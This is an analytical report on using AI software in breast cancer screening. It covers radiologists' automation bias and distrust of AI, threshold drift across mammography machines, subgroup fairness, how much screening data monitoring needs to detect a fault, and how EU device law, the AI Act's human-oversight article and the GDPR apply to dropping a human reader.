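AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whom six of the 10 readers wanted to recall when they read her mammogram without AI. After the AI marked three spots on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two readers still wanted to recall her. The low scores may have reassured the readers, even though the AI had flagged the spots as suspicious.

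The eye tracking is only weak evidence that readers searched less. When the AI had missed a cancer, they paused to look at a spot 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Such a small drop can hardly explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The readers may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 test mammograms, so the experiment also can't show the total effect in a screening programme. In ScreenTrustCAD, which also used Lunit's software, the first radiologist flagged 15 cancers that the AI had not. If that radiologist had seen the AI's marks and lost the same proportion of these cancers as the British readers did (45%), about 7 of the 261 cancers found by one radiologist plus AI would have been lost. That is about 0.1 per 1,000 women, much less than the gain of 1.4 per 1,000 in MASAI. This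 rough estimate ignores differences in thresholds and readers.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same one-sided effect in a set of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists double-read the mammograms and held consensus discussions, first without AI and six weeks later with it. With AI, they recalled 284 of the 379 women with cancer instead of 307, and 53 of the 379 healthy women instead of 124.

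When the individual readers changed their minds after seeing the AI's output, they nearly always dropped a suspicion (168 times, against 6 changes in the other direction). In 57 of those 168 cases, the woman had cancer. The readers were most likely to change their minds when they had seen only one sign of cancer or had rated the finding as mildly suspicious, and least likely when they had seen several signs.

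Experienced readers seem better at rejecting a false alarm than at finding a tumour the AI has left unmarked. An experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, supports the first point. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the false mark. The study was small, with nine readers and 20 scans.

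AI support can still make radiologists more accurate overall. Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening* describes another eye-tracking experiment, at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas (RSNA, 2025). AI can help radiologists find the many tumours it marks and make them more likely to miss the few it does not. MASAI measured the net effect in real screening. Radiologists found more cancers with AI and the number of interval cancers did not clearly change, so other gains made up for any misses that the scores and marks caused.

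### Too little trust

A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns of automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. The consensus discussions in ScreenTrustCAD may be an example of this aversion. Dembrower and her co-authors returned to these discussions in their 2025 paper and compared what happened to women depending on which readers, human or AI, had flagged them.

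The figures in this table cover 54,991 women and come from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The last column is calculated from the other figures and includes only cancers found after a recall. The table leaves out women flagged by both radiologists and the AI.

| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 women flagged |
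|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 25% | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 2.5% | 1.4 |

After discussion, women flagged by one radiologist were recalled three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, but a far smaller share of those recalled had cancer. The last two rows show a larger contrast. Women flagged by two radiologists were usually recalled, and only 1 in 40 of those recalled had cancer. Women flagged by both a radiologist and the AI were recalled less often, but a quarter of those recalled had cancer.

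Dembrower and colleagues conclude that radiologists relied differently on a colleague's suspicion than on the AI's, and that this may have reduced the software's benefit. But the table doesn't prove this difference in reliance, because average cancer rates among recalled women can be misleading.

The researchers acknowledge that subtler signs on the images, rather than distrust of the AI, could explain why radiologists recalled fewer of the women it flagged. Suppose the AI flags 100 women, 5 with an obvious mass and 95 with nothing visible, while a radiologist flags 100 women who all have the same slightly suspicious shadow. Radiologists who judged every image by the same standard might recall the 5 women with a mass and 20 of the women with a shadow. They would find cancer in a much larger share of the 5, even though they had not treated the AI's flags unfairly.

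A better test is to follow the women whom the radiologists cleared at the discussion. If many of those flagged only by the AI later turned out to have cancer at the spot it marked, the radiologists were too sceptical of the AI. ScreenTrustCAD has not published such data, but a British study has.

### What happened to the women whom arbitrators cleared

For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, published in March 2026, researchers selected 50,000 women screened at two London centres, mostly in 2016. They ran Google's software on the stored mammograms of 45,602 of them. The rest had implants, an unusual number of images or incomplete records. The researchers then compared the original pairs of readers with the original first reader plus the AI.

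In this study, twenty-two screening readers, working in pairs, made new decisions on 8,732 cases, including those from the original double reading. Earlier simulations had relied on guesses about what arbitrators would have decided. The pairs looked at the images and any earlier mammograms, then saw the first reader's notes together with either the second reader's notes or the AI's marks. The researchers knew which women had cancer diagnosed within 39 months, a period that includes the next screen.

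| Cancers by when they were diagnosed | Two readers, before arbitration | Two readers, after | Reader plus AI, before arbitration | Reader plus AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screens (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that surfaced later, while the two human readers had flagged 51. So the AI caught cancers that a second human reader would have missed, though it also flagged more healthy women. Arbitration removed most of this advantage, because the arbitrating pairs recalled only 31 of the 124 women flagged with AI and 21 of the 51 flagged without it. Arbitration was a second round of human judgement, and the pairs probably found the same tumours hard to see as the original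 readers had.

Overall, one human reader with AI was non-inferior to two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, while specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without it. Both sensitivities are low because the count includes cancers found up to three years later. But the researchers conclude that replacing the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

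The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 women who had cancer. For 84 of them, the researchers could compare the AI's marks with the tumour's location. In 24 women the AI had marked only the tumour. In another 20 it had marked the tumour along with other spots, and in 4 women with several tumours it had marked one but missed another. In the remaining 36 the marks were in the wrong place, so although the AI's verdict was right, its marks gave the arbitrators no good reason to agree.

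The same arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI 2,307 times, in 74% of the cases where it had flagged a healthy woman. If they had accepted all of the AI's flags, they would have recalled 2,400 more women to catch those 93 cancers, raising the recall rate from 4% to about 9%. Just under 4% of the additional women would have had cancer, and even that figure may be too high, because doctors might not have been able to confirm a tumour years before it was diagnosed.

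An additional yield of 4% is poor, but no worse than the 3.4% among women whom S:t Göran recalled on one radiologist's suspicion alone. A programme that considers those recalls worthwhile can't reject the AI's flags just because their yield is low.

The study also suggests why the arbitrators rejected correct warnings. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI could not use, and the arbitrators often said these had affected their decision. A suspicious spot that looks the same as it did three years earlier is less worrying. The software showed boxes around suspicious areas but no score, so a faint suspicion looked the same as a strong one. Women whose cancers the arbitrators dismissed also had more boxes in the wrong place, about 1.3 each. In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 readers who responded said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 said it was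 unreliable on calcifications (small calcium deposits that can be a sign of DCIS).

The researchers suggest that future software should compare images over time, identify the type of abnormality and display a confidence level for each mark. They also mention sending women with the very highest scores straight to further tests, without arbitration. In MASAI's safety analysis, radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women in the highest-scoring group. Recalling all of them would have increased recalls in the AI group by about a third. Nobody has reported how many of the 301 highest-scoring women whom radiologists did not recall later developed cancer.

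Eisemann and her co-authors leave the same question open for the alerts that radiologists in Germany rejected. They say each rejection could have correctly spared a woman unnecessary tests, or could have been a missed chance to find a cancer early.

The London arbitrators did this work outside normal hours, their decisions affected no patients, and only one of them had used AI before. Arbitrators who learn which of the AI's flags turn out to be cancer might start to accept more of the correct ones. Their workload would also change. The share of women sent to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that discusses only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the centre that discusses every flagged woman.

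### Eighty-four hours for one cancer

When the AI rates a mammogram as normal, radiologists have few correct warnings to discard, but they also have very few cancers to find. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists in the AI group found one cancer per roughly 7,700 examinations tagged normal. At the average of 39 seconds per examination, one radiologist would spend about 84 hours reading for each cancer found, and two would spend 168 hours between them. For examinations that the AI had not tagged, each radiologist would spend just over one hour per cancer found.

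Besides reading the examinations that AI had tagged as normal, radiologists held about 400 consensus discussions and recalled 95 women for each cancer they found in this group. These examinations accounted for 16% of all recalls in the AI group but 1% of the cancers. This is the strongest evidence for letting AI clear some mammograms alone, because nearly all of these recalls were false alarms.

The case for keeping the human reader is that AI misses some serious cancers, such as the 25 mm tumour in the Danish woman whose mammogram scored 2 and the four triple-negative cancers that only radiologists flagged in the German third-reader study. A reader can also respond to a lump the woman has reported or to a badly positioned image. Even if the law allowed a programme to drop the reader, nobody yet knows how many additional interval cancers would follow.

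A compromise would be to have only one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, as in Malmö and Copenhagen. At the German speed and yield, this would still take 84 hours of reading per cancer found, but it would free the second radiologist for mammograms where another opinion is more likely to matter. Software that compares mammograms with earlier ones might catch some of the cancers that only humans now notice. Vara's software already makes this comparison, which may partly explain why so few cancers were among the mammograms it tagged as normal.

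### Does the normal tag make readers careless?

Less careful reading is one possible reason why PRAIM's AI group found fewer cancers than the control group among examinations the AI rated normal. But what happened between the reading and the diagnosis doesn't fit this explanation.

| Per 1,000 examinations rated normal by the AI | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus discussions | 51.9 | 50.9 |
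| Recalls | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The AI group's radiologists flagged about as many women as the control group's did and recalled slightly more. If the tag had made them skim the images, they should have flagged fewer. The gap appears only at the biopsy stage. Perhaps doctors who knew about the tag were more easily reassured by the follow-up tests, or perhaps the AI group's radiologists flagged findings that were less suspicious. Because these counts are unadjusted, the gap could also come from differences in who read the mammograms.

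Psychologists have worried about attention in this kind of work since early studies found that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they watched. British readers typically go through 30 to 50 women's mammograms without a break, at about two a minute, according to Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. They designed a trial in which the two readers go through the batch in opposite orders. If attention fades towards the end, their lapses then fall on different women, so their misses are less correlated.

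But attention may not fade in this way. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that readers' performance mostly improved as they worked through a batch. The researchers suggest this is because mammograms are more varied than a radar screen, a tumour doesn't vanish after a few seconds, and readers can take as long as they need and care about the result.

These findings come from ordinary screening, where a British reader sees about one cancer in every 110 mammograms. They may not apply to a list of low-risk mammograms with one detectable cancer in several thousand. At the German rate, someone who read 11,000 such mammograms a year and no others would find one or two cancers in that time.

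Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found evidence that the share of cancers in a list can affect how radiologists judge the mammograms in it. In ordinary screening, the original readers had recalled 61% of the women with cancer in the test set and 2% of the healthy women. In the experiment, half of the women had cancer, and radiologists working without AI recalled 81% of those with cancer and 33% of the healthy women. Nobody had told the radiologists the proportion, but the researchers think that they gradually noticed it and became more suspicious. The proportion may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists in the experiment were not the original readers and did not have earlier mammograms. If it does have this effect, a list with almost no cancer could make readers less suspicious. Mixing low-risk and high-risk mammograms and hiding the scores until after the first look might prevent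 this, but would lose the time saved by reading the low-risk ones quickly.

### Keeping and learning the skill

Radiologists need practice to read mammograms well, and AI reduces the number they read. The London arbitrators read an average of 6,000 examinations a year. If AI did half of the readings and the number of readers stayed the same, the average would fall to 3,000, below the minimum of 3,500 suggested by the European guidelines. A programme could prevent this by using fewer readers, but it would then have fewer experienced readers available if it had to switch the AI off.

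Triage reduces radiologists' practice on cancers much less than reader replacement does. In the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 208 of the 244 cancers in the AI group were on screens that two radiologists read, so most cancers still gave two people practice. Reader replacement halves the number of readings for both cancers and healthy women. But under reader replacement the radiologist still has to search the whole image without help, while one who always works with AI marks may get less practice at searching.

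No one knows whether radiologists' own skills decline when they work with AI. MASAI could not easily have detected a decline, because its 16 radiologists also read the control group's mammograms and so kept practising without AI in about half of their sessions.

Training new readers is a more immediate problem. The programmes in Malmö and Copenhagen let only experienced radiologists read alone. Under such rules, a beginner would mostly read the high-risk group, as one of two readers. In MASAI, about 1 in 14 women in that group had a cancer found at screening, so a beginner who trained only on these mammograms could overestimate how common cancer is and see too little of the variation among healthy breasts.

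Beginners may also learn to rely on the AI before they can judge it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. According to AuntMinnie, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, wrote in an editorial on the British eye-tracking study that trainees need particular care for this reason.

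Researchers and teachers have proposed several remedies. Dratsch recommends showing how probable each AI result is, explaining how the system works and making sure radiologists feel responsible for their own decisions, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises trainees to write down every disagreement with the software, so that after a year they know where it tends to fail in their own department. A programme could also have all its readers work some sessions without AI, as the radiologists in Malmö did during the trial. This would keep the readers in practice and let the programme measure whether their unaided reading was getting worse.

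## How could an AI reader fail across a whole programme, and who would notice?

A tired radiologist who reads 50 women's mammograms an hour for four hours will have read those of 200 women, one or two of whom have cancer. A second reader may catch the mistakes, and the radiologist will probably be more alert the next day. If every screening centre in England used the same AI model, it would read the mammograms of about 41,000 women a week, including about 370 in whom screening normally finds cancer. A fault in the model, or in the images it receives, could affect all these women in the same way until somebody noticed. It could also affect the same woman twice, because the same model might read her next mammogram.

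### One threshold, three machines

An AI score depends partly on the machine that took the image, because manufacturers use different detectors and process the images differently. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. They first chose one threshold for all three types, a score of 23 out of 100, and then a separate threshold for each type.

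| Machine | Flagged, common threshold | Screen-detected cancers not flagged | Flagged, own threshold | Screen-detected cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |

With the common threshold, the AI failed to flag over a third of the cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images. A lower threshold helped only a little. The software's licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference. Blum and colleagues suspect that the developers trained the AI on too few Philips images.

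*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. All three did better on images from Philips machines than on those from GE machines. With a threshold set on Philips images, the systems found 13 to 33% fewer cancers in GE images than with one set on GE images. Using a GE threshold on Philips images raised detection by 11 to 33%, but it also raised false positives by 63 to 442%.

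An AI threshold that suits one age group may not suit another. In the Swedish data, a threshold set using only women in their forties more than doubled false positives across the whole screening population.

A software update on the mammography machines can change an AI's results even when the AI itself stays the same. In a test on stored images from Aberdeen, such an update raised the share of women the AI flagged from 8–13% a month to 24–39%, while the human reader's recall rate hardly changed. The hospital therefore paused changes to its machines during a later live study, which de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The vendor had recommended resetting the AI's threshold before that study began, but the team kept the old one because it lacked the time and could not get the change through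 the governance process.

### A fault that looks like an improvement

Radiologists soon complain about an AI that flags too many women, because it overloads the consensus discussion, but they have less reason to complain about one that flags too few, since it makes everyone's work easier. Suppose a programme uses the Swiss software for AI triage and sends every mammogram that scores 23 or higher to a second reader. One of its sites screens 10,000 women a year, and two radiologists would find 55 cancers among them. The site then replaces its Siemens machine with the Philips one.

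| Per 10,000 women | Siemens | Philips |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with a second reader | 2,350 | 500 |
| Cancers among them | 53 | 35 |
| Cancers that depend on a single reader | 2 | 20 |

If 12% of the cancers in the last row would have been found only by a second reader, as in the Dutch data on double reading, the site now misses about two more cancers a year. The true number could be higher, because the single reader also sees the AI's low score and may be reassured by it.

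Nobody at the site sees an error. The software produces a valid score for every woman, and the radiologists have less to read. The number of cancers detected falls from 55 to 53, but chance alone can change such a count by about 15 in either direction. The fall in second readings is obvious in that site's figures. But if the programme has ten sites of equal size and checks only the total, the share of women whose scans get a second reading falls from 23.5% to 21.7%, which could look like normal variation.

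### Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms

The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested one AI at several sites, first on stored mammograms and then in live screening. Researchers from Google, NHS hospitals and universities selected 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each of five screening services. Most had attended in 2015 or 2016. After exclusions for reasons such as implants, 115,973 women remained. The researchers counted all cancers diagnosed within 39 months: 876 from the original screen, 336 interval cancers and 789 from the next screen.

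| | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Women flagged at their first screen | 7.1% | 11.8% |

The AI's sensitivity was superior to the first reader's, and its specificity was non-inferior within a margin of 5 percentage points. Both sensitivities are low because the follow-up was long. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at the original screen.

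The AI did especially well at first screens, but at later screens it flagged more women than the human readers did. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but marked the exact spot in only 58% of those.

In a simulation where AI replaced the second reader, first and second readings fell by 46%, while arbitrations rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The 32% saving in reading time mentioned earlier counts each arbitration as five readings. The simulated 17.7% rise in detection includes every cancer that would have reached arbitration or further tests, including any that arbitrators might have dismissed. When real readers arbitrated cases from two of the five services in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that chance could explain.

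### Two weeks of live screening, then a new threshold

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the researchers ran the AI at 12 London sites belonging to two of the services. It scored the mammograms of 9,266 women, but its results did not affect their care. The researchers had set the AI's thresholds using images from about 2016, aiming for it to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader.

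| Women flagged | AI, old threshold | First reader | AI, new threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI flagged two to three times as many women as the first reader, so the researchers raised the thresholds after about two weeks. This brought the AI's flagging rate to the target at the first service, but at the second it still flagged more than twice as many women as the reader.

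The AI could tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case with cancer higher than one without, was 0.98 in both the stored and the live images. But its scores had shifted, so the old threshold was no longer right. One likely cause was a newer model of Hologic machine. In the stored images, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on that model and 6.3% of those imaged on the older one. The human readers had also become less likely to recall women since 2016.

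These results support testing an AI locally before anyone relies on it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reaches the same conclusion from 14 studies of AI reading alone. Their average AUC was 0.89, but results varied so widely that a new programme could expect an AUC anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

### Age, ethnicity and breast density

An AI can also work well on average and fail one group of women. Google's system showed no consistent weakness by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density compared with the first reader, but some groups were too small to rule one out. Among women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

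The researchers estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which means screening at least 17,000 women per group at England's detection rate. If 1 in 100 screened women belongs to a group, as in this study, a programme would have to screen 1.7 million women to include that many from the group. This would take the whole of England most of a year. The study also excluded women who had no later screen to confirm that they were healthy, which may have removed some who attend irregularly because of poverty or other disadvantages.

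The London arbitration study had the same problem, with fewer than 300 cancers in 25 of its 29 subgroups. Sensitivity on Siemens machines was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with two human readers, but this figure is based on 35 cancers.

Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, used 306,839 mammograms from three British centres to simulate using AI as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. Cancer detection fell slightly and by similar amounts in all groups, for example from 9.9 to 9.6 per 1,000 among white women and from 8.0 to 7.9 among all others. This is reassuring, but several of the researchers worked for the software's developer. Only one centre supplied data on ethnicity, and it was missing for 17% of that centre's mammograms. The researchers combined Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity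 women into one group, which could hide a problem in any one of them.

The evidence on breast density is clearer. All three systems that Schurz and colleagues tested did best in the least dense breasts and worst in the densest, as radiologists do. This alone is no reason to withhold AI from women with dense breasts, because radiologists in MASAI who used AI found a larger share of cancers than those without it, in this group as in others.

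In the United States, Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads* reports on a study in which all three characteristics affected the AI's results. Derek Nguyen, one of the study's researchers, says few demographically diverse databases exist for training such systems.

### How quickly can monitoring detect a fault?

A programme can see the AI's flag rate on the day of screening. In the London test, the AI typically finished within 18 minutes of screening, while the first human reading took two days. Biopsy results take weeks, and in Britain a full count of interval cancers takes at least three years.

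Rare events also need many more women. A rough formula for the number to compare before and after a change is:

women in each period = 7.84 × (a + b) ÷ (b − a)²

Here a is the old rate, b is the new one, and the factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. Britain has about 3.0 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. If a fault raised this by 20%, to 3.6, detecting the rise would require 7.84 × 0.0066 ÷ 0.0006², or about 144,000 women in each period.

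| Measure | First results | Change to detect | Women needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flag rate | Same day | 6% to 12% | 400 |
| AI flag rate | Same day | 6% to 5% | 8,600 |
| Recall rate | Days to weeks | 4% to 5% | 7,100 |
| Cancers found at screening | Weeks to months | 9.0 to 8.1 per 1,000 | 166,000 |
| Interval cancers | Up to three years | 3.0 to 4.5 per 1,000 | 26,000 |
| Interval cancers | Up to three years | 3.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 | 144,000 |

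A centre that screens 50,000 women a year would notice a doubled flag rate in two working days. To detect the 20% rise in interval cancers, it would need almost three years of screening and then three more until the last women were due back. England as a whole would screen enough women in under four weeks but would still have to wait three years for the outcomes. Long historical records would roughly halve the number of women who would need to be screened. Counting only the interval cancers found in the first year after screening would also give an earlier warning. There are fewer of these, but according to Blum and colleagues they are the ones that readers are most likely to have missed.

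A normal flag rate does not prove that the AI is working, because the AI may be flagging the wrong women. On the Swiss Philips machines, the separate threshold brought the flag rate closer to that of the other machines, but the AI still failed to flag a quarter of the cancers.

### What the second human reading used to reveal

Double reading constantly checks each reader against the other. If one radiologist starts to miss cancers, the other keeps finding them, and the programme can notice the decline without waiting for interval cancers to appear.

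Reader replacement preserves part of this check. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI did not flag 15 of the 261 cancers (6%) found by one radiologist plus AI. If that share rose to 36%, as on the Swiss Philips machines with the common threshold, a centre could detect the change after about 7,600 women, or two months of screening. The check works only if the radiologist reads without seeing the AI's result, and it can't reveal cancers that both miss.

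In AI triage, an unusually high number of cancers found in low-scoring mammograms would be a warning that the scores are wrong. But the single reader of these mammograms knows the score and may search less carefully, which would weaken the warning. If nobody read the low-scoring mammograms, the first evidence of missed cancers would be the interval cancers.

A programme could send a random sample of single-read mammograms to a second radiologist who doesn't know the AI's score. This would show whether single readers had become quicker to clear women, but it would reveal little about missed cancers. Suppose a centre with MASAI's triage screens 50,000 women a year and sends 5% of its 46,000 single-read mammograms to a second reader. At MASAI's rates, the first reader would find about two cancers a year in those 2,300 mammograms, and the second would find perhaps one more every three or four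 years. The sample would be more useful if several programmes pooled their results, or if it consisted mainly of mammograms that scored just below the threshold for double reading.

Fixed test sets are a better way to check a new version of the AI. Before switching, the programme runs the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms, whose outcomes it already knows, and compares the results. The set need not be huge. Schurz and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy figures from 40,889 consecutive examinations as from a set of 5,201 with a high proportion of cancers, after a statistical correction for that proportion. But old images can't show how the AI will respond to a new X-ray machine. To test that, de Vries and colleagues suggest that staff X-ray phantoms, which are objects that imitate a breast, before and after a change.

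Staged updates would limit the damage from anything these tests miss. A new version could first run silently beside the old one, as Google's system did in London, then go live at one site before the others. Someone also has to compare the sites. The researchers in the Google study call for independent, central monitoring. One aim of the EDITH trial is to develop a method for this, according to the ISRCTN registry.

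The monitoring also has to cover mammograms that never reach the AI. In the live Aberdeen study, an old coding error ended radiographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the AI never received the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible. Two radiologists read every mammogram anyway, so no woman lost a reading. In a programme where AI had replaced the second reader, the same fault would leave these women with only one reading unless the system sent mammograms without an AI score to a second radiologist.

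## What do laws and guidelines require of the human reader?

To replace a human reader with AI, a hospital needs software that is legal to sell for that purpose and a screening programme whose rules allow a single human reading. It also needs to know who would be liable if the remaining reader missed a cancer. Different laws and authorities govern these matters, so a hospital may be allowed to buy the software but not to replace a radiologist with it.

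### What a CE mark allows

Software that helps diagnose disease is a medical device under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, and it needs a CE mark before a company can sell it. The regulation puts such software in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm an error could do. Companies can't certify their own products in these classes. A notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, has to check the clinical evidence and the company's quality management.

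The certificate covers only the intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer describes in its instructions and advertising. If the instructions describe the software as an aid for a radiologist who reads every mammogram, the manufacturer only has to show that it works as an aid. A screening programme that used it to clear women without a human reader would go beyond the intended purpose and could take on the manufacturer's legal obligations.

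A CE mark also doesn't guarantee good results at a particular site. The software in the Swiss study, for example, did badly on Philips machines even though it was licensed for them.

### Article 14 and its dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds further rules for AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs a notified body's assessment. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI meant solely for purposes such as efficiency or automation. The change would probably not help a company that sells AI triage as a way to save time, because mammography software is usually a medical device in its own right.

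The Act's rules on human oversight are in Article 14. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the manufacturer must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
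- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Article 14 does not require two human readers. It does require two people for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (Police and border authorities can be exempt.)

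The amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the rules apply to mammography software from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That is a year later than originally planned.

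Even then, a system already on the market is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. A clinic could therefore keep using an older version that Article 14 never covered. Manufacturers and regulators may disagree about whether retraining a model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities fall under a separate rule, which could affect publicly run screening.

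Article 14 may also apply to medical devices in a reduced form. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal protection, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. Manufacturers have little official guidance in the meantime. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

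### Could a human correct the AI's mistakes?

The next table compares the arrangements on the requirement that a person can override the AI.

| Arrangement | Who could correct a wrong "normal" | Who could correct a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reader replacement | The one radiologist who reads the mammogram | The consensus discussion |
| AI triage, as in MASAI | One radiologist, or two for the highest scores | The same radiologists |
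| Normal tags with a safety net | Two radiologists | The radiologist who sees the alert, then the consensus discussion |
| AI as an added third reader | The two radiologists who have already read the mammogram | The radiologists who review the AI's flags |
| No human reads low-risk mammograms | Nobody, unless something else prompts a check | Radiologists, provided that no score triggers an automatic recall |

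The first four arrangements seem to meet this requirement, because a radiologist reads every mammogram and can disagree with the AI. But Article 14 does little to ensure that the radiologist disagrees often enough. It requires manufacturers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the experiments described earlier suggest that even experienced readers follow wrong suggestions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on manufacturers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In screening, for example, the hospital rather than the manufacturer may decide how many mammograms a radiologist reads in an hour.

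The arrangement in which nobody reads the low-risk mammograms is much harder to reconcile with Article 14. A manufacturer could argue that overseeing the system as a whole is enough. Staff could monitor how many women the AI clears, have radiologists read a random sample and switch the software off if something looks wrong. The text doesn't explicitly require a person to check every result, and it allows oversight to be proportionate. But overseers must also be able to override the AI "in any particular situation", and a radiologist can't override a wrong all-clear on a mammogram that nobody has looked at. The stricter interpretation seems closer to the text, though a court or official guidance would have to settle the question.

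Data protection law could be another obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Telling a woman that she needs no further tests because the AI alone rated her mammogram as normal could be such a decision.

A programme that has replaced its second readers can use the stop button safely only if it also finds radiologists to take over the AI's readings. At S:t Göran, that would be more than 1,000 additional readings a week.

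### May a programme drop a reader?

The European Commission's breast screening guidelines suggest adding AI support to double reading, but suggest against replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading. Germany's PRAIM arrangement therefore follows the guidelines, while MASAI's triage and S:t Göran's reader replacement appear to go against them.

Both recommendations are conditional and based on evidence of very low certainty, so a programme could reasonably choose differently. They also seem to predate the most important results. According to the European Commission's *Working groups*, the guideline group decided on its AI recommendations in July 2023, before MASAI or ScreenTrustCAD had published any results from live screening. The advice against single reading was still in the guidelines in July 2026, after MASAI's interval cancer results had been published.

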